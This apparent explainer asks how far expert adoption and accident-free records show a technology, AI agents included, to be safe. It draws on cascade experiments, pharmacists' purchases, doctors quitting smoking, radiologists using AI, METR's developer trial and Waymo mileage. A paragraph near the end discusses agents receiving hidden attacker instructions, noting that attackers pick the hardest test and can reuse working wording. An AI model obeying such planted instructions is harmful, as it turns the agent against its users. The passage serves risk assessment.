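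Doctors seem to influence one another when a drug's merits are less clear. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a new drug for a chronic and potentially fatal viral infection. Doctors could not quickly see whether it worked, and there was little long-term evidence comparing it with its two rivals. Even after accounting for sales calls to individual doctors, the researchers found that colleagues influenced whether doctors adopted the drug. Colleagues who prescribed it heavily had more influence than those who prescribed it a little. Doctors may therefore rely on one another most when none of them can see a drug's long-term effects.

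### Enthusiasm and perceived risk

The inequality treats an adopter's benefit and her estimate of the danger as separate quantities, but people tend to mix them up. Surveys find that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. Yet one would expect risk and benefit to rise together among the activities society allows, because it usually bans those that are very risky and bring little benefit.

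Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked a technology rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the reverse. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people use a shortcut, the affect heuristic, in which they consult a general good or bad feeling about something instead of working out its risks and benefits separately.

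Another explanation is that people work out whether a technology is good on balance and use that answer to rate both its risks and its benefits. Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by hurrying people, because time pressure limits calculation more than it limits feeling. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, and gave about half the students only about five seconds per rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings, calculated separately for each item, averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 in the hurried group and 0.07 in the other.

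The study was small, and its result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. When the researchers calculated a correlation across the items for each student, the averages were closer together, at −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was only borderline significant.

In a second experiment, more relevant to adoption, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to make a technology, such as nuclear power, seem better or worse. People who learned that the benefits were large judged the risks to be lower, and people who learned that the risks were large judged the benefits to be lower. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment in two larger studies covering three technologies and got much the same result, except that people who learned that the benefits were small did not judge the risks to be higher.

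A tool can seem safer to its users merely because it has become more useful. Suppose an engineer uses an agent all day, recommends it to her friends and says that worries about it are exaggerated. An outsider might count these as three pieces of evidence that the agent is safe, but all three could come from her pleasure in how well it works. Her opinion of the risk is additional evidence only if she formed it some other way, for instance by trying to make the agent fail.

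### Pressure and embarrassment at work

JetBrains found that 90% of developers use coding agents at work at least weekly, but the choice may not be theirs. According to Orosz, managers at Meta now look at how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) each engineer uses when they compare performance. An engineering manager there told Orosz that the number is neither good nor bad in itself. But managers see someone who achieves little and uses few tokens as a clear low performer, and heavy use counts in favour of someone who achieves a lot. Uber calls engineers who use agents at least 20 days a month "power users", and its chief executive has publicly praised their productivity. Orosz concludes that not using AI heavily has become a career risk at large technology companies, regardless of the quality of an engineer's work.

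The pressure to use AI reaches beyond a few famous companies, though surveys measure it only loosely. IT Brew's *Developers fear performance evaluations based on AI data* describes a survey of 700 practitioners and managers in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and India, commissioned by the software company Harness. In the survey, 54% of developers said they fear evaluations linked to their use of AI, but this doesn't show how many would use AI less if nobody were watching. Nis Frome, an executive at Coderbyte, told IT Brew that developers will probably use AI when it makes sense and not when it doesn't. He also said that an engineer can use many tokens without being very productive. Where employers count tokens, the amount of use may therefore be as misleading as the number of users.

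Adoption is considerably weaker evidence of safety even when only some experts are pressured to adopt. In the earlier example, 90% of experts adopt a safe tool and 20% adopt a dangerous one. If half of them work for employers who require the tool and the rest choose as before, 95% adopt it if it is safe and 60% if it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.6. If an outsider could find out which experts had a free choice, the likelihood ratio for each of their adoptions would still be 4.5.

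Workers can also have reasons to use AI less than they would like. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. They knew that a personnel specialist would rate them and that 30% would be offered more work at double the pay. Some knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

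Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%, when their reliance was visible, even though they all knew that the specialist had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. Almog's evidence suggests that they feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. This fear was reasonable, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with their own pay depending on the accuracy of the person they were paired with, they penalized three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

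Embarrassment of this kind makes an adoption better evidence, as in the last row of the table, because the adopter must think the tool is worth the harm to her reputation. But it makes a refusal worse evidence, because people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the tool. Almog's two groups had the same AI and differed only in who could see them use it, so the extra refusals had nothing to do with its quality. Even a rare refusal is informative only if the person refused because of something she knew about the technology.

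It is hard to tell whether software engineers feel more pressure to use AI or to hide that they use it. Sorting images with an AI's advice differs a lot from delegating work to an agent, and an engineer whose manager rewards heavy use has little reason to hide it. But Almog also cites a study in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Adoption surveys may therefore overstate how freely people adopt AI in some workplaces and understate how much they use it in others.

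### When a choice is informative

A choice reveals most about safety when the person choosing would suffer the harm, has a good alternative and gets no reward for the choice itself. For example, an engineer might pay for an agent herself and let it organize the files on her home computer, though she could easily do the job by hand and no employer will ever know. If the agent saves her $200 worth of effort and losing the files would cost her $10,000, her choice shows that she puts the chance of losing them below 2%. It reveals little about harm the agent might do to strangers. She might use an agent a hundred times as much at work, yet that use might reveal much less about how safe she thinks it is.

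The same test applies within a workplace to what people do beyond their employer's requirements. If a company requires its engineers to use an agent but lets them decide how much it may do without approval, their permission settings reveal more about their trust in it than their use does. It also helps to know which alternatives an adopter turned down. A doctor who picks one of four similar antibiotics at the same price has compared their known side effects, at least roughly, while an engineer whose company has licensed a single agent may have compared nothing.

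## Do experts herd less and judge risk better than other users?

When people freely choose a technology that could harm them, their choice reveals what they believe about the risk, but they may be wrong. Experts' choices deserve more weight than other people's if experts copy one another less or know more about the harm. Economists have tested copying in laboratory experiments. The best evidence about what experts know comes from what they buy, and stop buying, for themselves.

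### Herding in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. In the basic version, one urn holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other holds two marked *b* and one marked *a*. Players take turns drawing a ball from the chosen urn in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. They hear earlier guesses but never see earlier draws, and they earn money for guessing right.

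Each ball indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time, so two matching guesses at the start should set off a cascade. Anderson and Holt's players formed cascades in most rounds where the early guesses made this rational.

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people in such games were using Bayes' rule. A player whose ball agrees with the crowd makes the same guess whether she uses Bayes' rule or just trusts her ball, so researchers can distinguish the two only when the ball and the crowd disagree. In their experiment, the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

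In 2010 the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from many cascade experiments and estimated that players who would have earned more on average by going against their own signal to follow others did so only 44% of the time. His estimate allowed for earlier players' mistakes, which make their guesses less worth following.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, put the figure at 60%, using a largely overlapping collection of 13 experiments with 2,948 participants. They used the signal accuracy that the experimenters had set and announced to players, whereas Weizsäcker had estimated it from the balls that players happened to draw. That estimate could make a player who reasoned correctly from the announced accuracy look mistaken. Players whose own signal was the better guide followed it 92% of the time.

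In both analyses, people trusted their own signals too much. In the later one, players went against their signal at least half the time only when doing so had at least a 61% chance of being right. The mistake cost them little, since players who should have followed others still earned 87% of what they could have.

It also makes a crowd better evidence than the cascade model implies. Suppose private signals are 70% accurate and two people have already adopted a tool. In the model, anyone with an unfavourable signal would now always follow the crowd, but suppose they do so only 60% of the time. The next person then adopts 88% of the time if the tool is safe (the 70% with favourable signals, plus 60% of the other 30%) and 72% of the time if it is dangerous. Her adoption has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.22, and ten such adoptions in a row have a ratio of about 7.4. The true figure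 would be lower if people follow a long row of adopters more readily than a short one. But even with a safe tool, ten adoptions in a row would happen only 28% of the time, so an outsider who sees no refusals should wonder whether anyone is recording them.

### Traders and students

Most players in these experiments were students, who have no professional practice in reading other people's decisions. Alevy, Haigh and List ran the game for *Information Cascades* (2006) with 55 traders and other professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 undergraduates from the University of Maryland. The professionals and students played 15 rounds in separate groups of five or six. The stakes were $4 a round for the professionals and $1 for the students, and the experimenter announced the correct urn after each round.

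When the best choice was to ignore their own ball, the students did so 61% of the time and the professionals 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. The professionals departed from Bayes' rule slightly more often overall, but the two groups earned similar amounts.

One reason is that the professionals had less to gain from following each other. If everyone reasons perfectly and the first two players make the same guess, there is a 67% chance they are right even when the third player draws a ball that points the other way. But the early players made mistakes, and Alevy and colleagues estimated that the real chance was 59% among the students and only 51% among the professionals, who therefore lost almost nothing by trusting their own ball.

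In a harder version of the game, the experimenters added four *a* balls to each urn. Drawing an *a* was now weak evidence of which urn it was, while a *b* was stronger evidence, so one *b* could outweigh two *a*'s. Both groups still tended to count the *a*'s and *b*'s rather than weigh them. When counting gave the wrong answer, the students chose correctly 49% of the time and the professionals 42%. Professional experience evidently did not stop people from confusing the amount of evidence with its strength.

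The professionals were better at avoiding bad cascades. In the harder version, 12% of their cascade decisions led to the wrong urn, compared with 25% of the students'. Unlike the students, they were more willing to follow others when the players before them had reasoned well in earlier rounds. They also learned between the first three rounds and the last three, as their rate of joining wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2% and their rate of joining correct ones rose from 24% to 46%. The students' rates did not change significantly.

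The experts herded about as much as the novices but were choosier about whom they followed. That skill depended on seeing the right answer after every round, which showed them who had been reasoning well. If a profession has to wait twenty years to find out who was right about a solvent, its members cannot learn whom to follow in this way.

### Pharmacists' headaches

In 2013, 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin cost $6.29 on the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. CVS's own brand, with the same active ingredient and dose, cost $1.99. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) combined several years of household shopping records with a survey of shoppers' knowledge and occupations. The average shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

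Bronnenberg and colleagues compared people who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter, adjusting for income, and found that pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy store-brand pills. Free samples at work do not seem to explain the result, because occupation had a sizable effect even among shoppers who were not currently employed. These purchases are good evidence of what pharmacists believe, because they or their families will take the pills, the alternative is on the same shelf, and nobody rewards them for their choice.

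The difference seems to come from specific knowledge. The average shopper got 59% right when asked to name the active ingredients of well-known headache remedies, compared with 89% for pharmacists and 90% for physicians. Registered nurses knew far more than lawyers, despite having less schooling and lower pay. Among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands as safe as national ones, occupation made hardly any difference.

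The knowledge also applied mostly within the expert's own field. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper, but people in health care were no more likely than others to buy them. Chefs did buy more store-brand headache remedies, so some of what they knew may have carried over. A physician's choice of software presumably deserves about as much weight as a lawyer's, since neither is an expert in software.

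Even within their field, pharmacists know some things better than others. They know from their training that two tablets contain the same drug, but not whether something went wrong at the factory. In 2006, for example, a widely publicized recall followed the discovery that some store-brand acetaminophen pills could contain metal fragments.

### Mortgage managers' houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. After the crash, many people suspected that the managers who ran this business had known house prices were about to collapse and had carried on because others would bear the losses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at the managers' own homes, where the managers would bear the losses themselves.

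They drew 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the industry's main conference in 2006 and traced their property deals in public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

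In 2005, the managers neither bought less nor sold more than the analysts and lawyers. For every 100 homeowners in each group, the managers made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for how many people already had several homes, the gap with the analysts was clear, but the gap with the lawyers could have been chance. The managers also sold slightly fewer homes that year than either group. Over the whole decade, their property did worse than the analysts' and lawyers'.

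Large bonuses probably explain some of the buying, though the analysts' incomes had risen too. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though doing so was difficult at the time. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their own homes are not evidence of what they thought of subprime loans, the riskiest mortgages. Still, the study makes it unlikely that most of them foresaw a general crash in house prices.

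The managers' jobs gave them reasons to carry on even if they saw the danger, so an outsider who knew this might sensibly have ignored their professional enthusiasm and looked at their private purchases instead. Those purchases would still have misled the outsider, because the managers believed in the market. Looking at the choices experts make for themselves removes the distortion from incentives, but it doesn't correct for the experts' own ignorance of the risk.

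The pharmacists faced a question with a settled answer, printed on the package. The managers had more information about mortgages than almost anyone, but they had to judge whether house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Cheng and colleagues cite anecdotes that prominent traders thought this could not happen. People also tend to give too little weight to rare events they have never experienced.

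The managers did get plenty of feedback. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, so a manager who bought a home and checked its value a year later usually found that it had risen. But she would have seen the same rise whether or not a crash was coming. Frequent feedback makes people confident, but it makes them accurate only if they would have gotten different feedback when they were wrong.

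### Doctors and cigarettes

In October 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent a questionnaire about smoking to Britain's doctors. About 69% of the men replied, or 34,440. Only 17% of these men were lifelong non-smokers, according to *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004), the report on the study's first 50 years.

In the first half of the twentieth century, hardly anyone, doctors included, suspected how dangerous smoking was. The diseases it caused took decades to appear, and smoking was so common that doctors had few non-smoking men to compare their patients with. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020), a review of the research, describes two German studies from 1939 and 1943 that compared lung cancer patients with people who did not have cancer and found that most of the patients smoked. Scientists writing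 in English rarely cited these studies until much later, partly because of the Second World War.

Around 1950, researchers in Western Europe and North America published several more such comparisons, and one team concluded that smoking was "a cause, and an important cause" of lung cancer. By 1954, deaths among the British doctors themselves had begun to confirm it. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, an earlier report on the same study, followed what the doctors did next:

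| Year | Cigarettes per day, average for all male doctors | As a share of what British men of the same age smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 9.1 | 88% |
| 1956 | 7.7 | 68% |
| 1966 | 5.0 | 51% |
| 1971 | 3.6 | 37% |

Some of the fall came from smokers dying, but the doctors who answered the last questionnaire had themselves averaged 8.7 cigarettes a day in 1951, so most of it came from doctors smoking less. The youngest doctors changed the most. Those in their early twenties in 1951 smoked 63% as much as other men their age then, and 22% as much twenty years later.

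The 88% may understate how closely doctors' smoking had once resembled everyone else's, because some doctors could have read the 1950 studies and cut down before the questionnaire arrived. Doctors aged 65 to 69 in 1951 even smoked about one and a half times as much as other men their age.

Medical training therefore gave doctors little or no protection while the evidence was missing, but it seems to have helped them act once the evidence appeared. Newspaper readers could learn about the studies too, yet doctors quit smoking much faster. They may have understood the research better, believed it more readily, or felt embarrassed to smoke in front of patients. But they were acting on incomplete evidence. According to Doll and colleagues, researchers greatly underestimated the effects of lifelong smoking as late as the 1980s. The 50-year results showed that men born between 1900 and 1930 who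 kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years earlier than those who never smoked, and that stopping at 50 regained about six of those years.

### Is abandonment better evidence than adoption?

The fact that British doctors smoked was very weak evidence about the safety of smoking, and an outsider would have learned much more from seeing them quit. The earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of experts give up a safe product in a given year, because they tire of it or find something better, and that 30% give up a dangerous one once there is evidence against it. If an expert gives the product up, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one-sixth, which lowers the probability that the product is safe from 50% to about 14%. If she keeps using it, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises that probability from 50% to only about 58%.

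People who abandon a product have used it, so they know what they are giving up. Smokers who quit must also overcome a strong habit. And because people who abandon a product are breaking with the crowd, the cascade that may have led them to adopt it cannot explain why they left.

People do abandon safe products, though. A doctor may stop prescribing a drug because a cheaper one is available. The figures for doctors' smoking are convincing largely because Doll and Peto compared doctors with other men of the same age. If cigarettes had only become expensive or unfashionable, the other men should have cut down about as much. Without such a comparison, an outsider would need to ask people why they stopped using a product.

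People can also abandon something by imitating others, and Bikhchandani and colleagues give the rise and fall of surgical fads as an example. The first few people to leave may have good reasons while everyone else is following them. Thousands of doctors stopped smoking after reading the same few studies, so their decisions were not thousands of separate tests. Someone able to evaluate the studies herself would have learned little more from watching the doctors, but a patient who couldn't would have learned that people who could were convinced enough to give up something they enjoyed.

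The invented 30% applies only if evidence exists. Before 1950, doctors were about as likely to quit smoking as they would have been if cigarettes were harmless, so whether a doctor quit was weak evidence about lung cancer. Informed users abandoning a technology is stronger evidence than their adopting it, but it usually happens late. Their continued use is reassuring only if someone has already done the kind of study that would have led them to stop.

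### Radiologists and an AI's second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when assessing chest X-rays from real past cases. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, so it was much less capable than current systems. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

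On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but this improved their diagnoses only when the predictions were very confident, and uncertain predictions made their diagnoses worse.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds, raising the probability to 75%. If the AI's prediction were equally strong and independent evidence, it would triple the odds again, raising the probability to 90%. If the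 prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 75%.

The second mistake was more harmful. In the researchers' model, a radiologist who only gives the AI too little weight still benefits from its help, but one who wrongly treats it as independent can do worse than without it. The researchers calculated that, because of these errors, it would be best to leave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

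Despite years of reading X-rays, these radiologists had not learned how to combine their judgement with a machine's, and they may not learn it in ordinary practice either. If no definitive test exists, a radiologist who changes her diagnosis after seeing the AI's prediction will often never find out whether she was right to. So even if all the radiologists at a hospital liked their AI, that would be weak evidence that it improves their diagnoses.

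### Programmers and the clock

Even programmers, who would seem much better placed because code that fails often does so within minutes, can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. It allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

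METR began a larger trial later in 2025, and the results it reported in February 2026 no longer showed the slowdown. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% or so for developers who had been in the first trial and about 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably bigger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

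The misjudgement in the first trial is harder to dismiss as a product of old tools. The developers knew at once whether their code ran, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they couldn't directly tell whether it had saved time. METR could find out only by randomly assigning many tasks to be done with or without AI. By 2026, even that was becoming difficult because developers were reluctant to work without it. A technology can become so popular among experts that too few will go without it to measure its effects, much as the popularity of cigarettes left doctors with few non-smokers to compare.

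### What experts are in a position to know

Experts judge a property well when they get quick, frequent feedback that would reveal their mistakes. The traders got such feedback after every round. A programmer gets it on whether an agent's code runs, how often the agent misreads her instructions and how tiresome it is to correct. If thousands of programmers keep using an agent by choice, it is very probably acceptable on all three counts.

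Fast feedback is not enough without a comparison, as the developers' timekeeping showed. The expert doesn't always have to make that comparison herself. Pharmacists rely on chemistry that other people worked out, and British doctors acted on death records that no single practice could have assembled. On slow or rare harms, an expert's opinion is about as reliable as the research available to her, and her own experience adds little.

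To judge how much an expert's choice reveals about a particular danger, an outsider can ask how the expert would have found out if she were wrong. A pharmacist choosing a headache remedy could point to the list of ingredients, while a mortgage manager in 2005 could have pointed only to house prices that had kept rising.

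## How much does a record of use without disaster prove?

A good enough count of failures would have exposed the risks that the mortgage managers and the doctors who smoked misjudged. Someone who doubts experts' judgement can therefore ignore it and look only at a technology's operating record. How dangerous could a tool still be if people have used it a million times without a disaster?

### The rule of three

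Suppose a tool fails with a fixed probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. Then:

P(no failures in *n* uses) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

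*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians apply the rule of three to a record of *n* uses without a failure. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time, so they say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The rule works well when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can say only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

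A million sessions with an AI agent without a failure would put its failure rate below about 3 per million. If people run ten million sessions a day, that rate still allows up to about 30 failures a day, and the million sessions amount to less than two and a half hours of use.

The rule can also be restated as a likelihood ratio. If a safe tool never fails, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is 1 divided by the chance that a dangerous tool would produce the same record. The ratio therefore depends on how often the dangerous tool fails.

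| Clean sessions | Likelihood ratio if a dangerous tool fails once in 10,000 sessions | If it fails once in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| 30,000 | 20 | 1.03 |
| 1 million | more than a trillion | 2.7 |
| 3 million | more than a trillion | 20 |

The same 30,000 sessions are strong evidence against the more common failure but almost no evidence against the rarer one, and rarer failures are often more serious.

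The limit of 3/*n* is an upper bound, though, not a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss two contrast agents, substances that make tissue easier to see on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But the old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record barely distinguishes the two.

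Winkler and colleagues started instead from the belief that the new agent was about as risky as the old one on average, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate was 0.022%, and they were 95% sure the risk was below 0.11%. Someone with good reasons to expect a product to be safe can reasonably worry much less than the rule of three suggests, but most of the reassurance then comes from those reasons.

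Using the limit as a cautious estimate can even lead people to underestimate a danger. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the researchers had assumed the highest false-positive rate that the rule of three allows, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, which raised her chance to 5.3%.

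### Cars and aircraft

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles of driving. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This again follows the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

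Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough to sell. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that people may therefore be unable to measure the cars' safety until many are on the road. It adds that releasing imperfect cars might improve them sooner and save more lives overall.

Waymo's public driverless taxi service, which operates in several American cities, has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, as of June 2026. Waymo reports that in the 220.6 million miles to March, its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any injury, the figures were about 156 and 860.

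The difference in injuries showed up long before that. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes by automated driving systems, describes a comparison at 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below that of human drivers. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.08 deaths over that distance, so having no deaths would have proved almost nothing about Waymo's death rate. Even now, Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. With one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles in total to pass the same test.

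For the software that keeps an aircraft in the air, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

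Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a clean run is likely to continue. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the answer is:

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

where *t*₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 100 is 91% and the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours needs to have seen a billion already.

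Engineers in other fields often have reason to be more confident, because they can build a structure far stronger than it needs to be and expect it to survive ordinary loads. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this rarely works for software, because programs fail when particular events coincide, not when some identifiable stress gets too high.

### What counts as a use?

These calculations depend on an accurate *n*, which should include only the occasions when the harm could have happened and somebody would have noticed. There can be far fewer such occasions than uses.

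Uses may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each run 1,000 clean sessions with an agent, and whether the agent fails depends entirely on how a company has set it up. The record then contains 1,000 independent trials, not a million, and is consistent with up to 3 dangerous set-ups per thousand companies. Failures that share a cause can also happen together. Littlewood and Strigini mention that America's Bell telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in a recent software update caused switches across AT&T's long-distance network to knock one another out for about nine hours.

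Backup systems have the same problem. If two programs each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli note that a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

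A clean record may also not hold when conditions change. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Waymo says that none of its cities gets significant snow. Its record is therefore evidence that more driving of the same kind would be safe, but reveals little about driving on a country road in a blizzard. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. An agent's clean record from months when people checked every command doesn't show that it will be safe once they stop.

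The product may change as well. When programmers fix one fault, they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a program. They also considered how to use a method's past successes to predict whether its next product will succeed. An observer who knows only that *n* products in a row have succeeded should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If a company has released five safe versions of an agent, the formula gives the sixth an 86% chance of being safe. That may be too high, because the formula treats the sixth version as another item of the same kind, and a new AI model can differ from the last one in ways that nobody has measured.

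Unreported failures raise the limit. If users notice and report only a fraction *c* of failures, *n* sessions with no reports show only that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ (*c* × *n*). When one failure in a hundred gets reported, the limit after a million sessions without a report is 300 failures per million, or 3,000 a day at ten million sessions a day.

Comparisons can go wrong for the same reason. Driverless-car companies have to report any contact that causes damage, whereas American drivers fail to report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) therefore sorted through 736 crashes involving automated cars to find those that a human driver would probably have reported. IIHS reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that only 22% qualified, including 64 in about 50 million miles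 driven by Waymo's driverless cars. Comparing the raw count of automated crashes with police records would have made the cars look far more dangerous than they are.

A rising number of incident reports can make a technology look more dangerous when people are only using it more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving automated cars with miles driven in California and found about 1.67 incidents per million miles. It suggests that incidents rose because the cars drove more, not because they became more dangerous. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the incidents came from several places while the mileage came only from California. Still, interpreting the number of failures of any fast-growing technology requires knowing how much people used it.

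Attackers undermine the calculation most, because they choose when the tool faces its hardest test. Suppose an agent has run a million sessions, only 20 of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and it ignored the instructions every time. For this harm, *n* is 20, and the agent could obey such instructions as often as 14% of the time. Even that figure holds only if future attacks resemble past ones. An attacker who finds wording that works can use it everywhere the next day, so the failure rate before the discovery is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

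### Harms that take years

Suppose a million people start using a product in the same year, and it will give 1% of them a disease exactly twenty years later. After three years, nobody is ill. Someone who applied the rule of three to the million users would conclude that the product harms at most 3 of them, although 10,000 will fall ill seventeen years later.

The arithmetic was correct, but *n*, the number of users who had reached the twentieth year, was zero. Using all users' combined three million years of use instead would not have helped. A million people followed for three years revealed no cases, while a thousand followed for twenty years would have revealed about ten.

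When adoption is fast, most users have used a product for much less time than it has existed. If the number of users doubles every year until it reaches a million, only about 31,000 of them have been using the product for five years or more. A harm that affects 1% of users after five years would have produced about 310 cases by then, with nearly 9,700 still to come among existing users.

The delay before a real disease appears varies from person to person, so a few cases usually appear early. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 cases appeared within three years, ten of the million users would be ill by then. Doctors might recognize ten cases of a very rare disease as a warning, particularly if they knew what the patients had in common, but they would not notice ten extra heart attacks. With asbestos, physicians had to connect diseases to jobs that some patients had left long before.

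### What a large clean record does establish

A large clean record shows that prompt, visible harms are rare under the conditions in which people used the technology. If an agent wiped its user's disk once in 10,000 sessions, we would expect about a hundred wiped disks in a million sessions, and their owners would complain. If there are no such complaints, a sceptic should stop fearing this accident under similar use.

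Wide use can also reveal faults that no expert working alone would find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. An engineer using one copy could go a whole career without seeing such a fault, but a million copies running all the time would trigger it about 200 times a year. A million ordinary users are therefore better than a hundred excellent testers at finding faults that cause quick, recognizable failures, if somebody collects their reports.

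### Why uneventful experience reassures people

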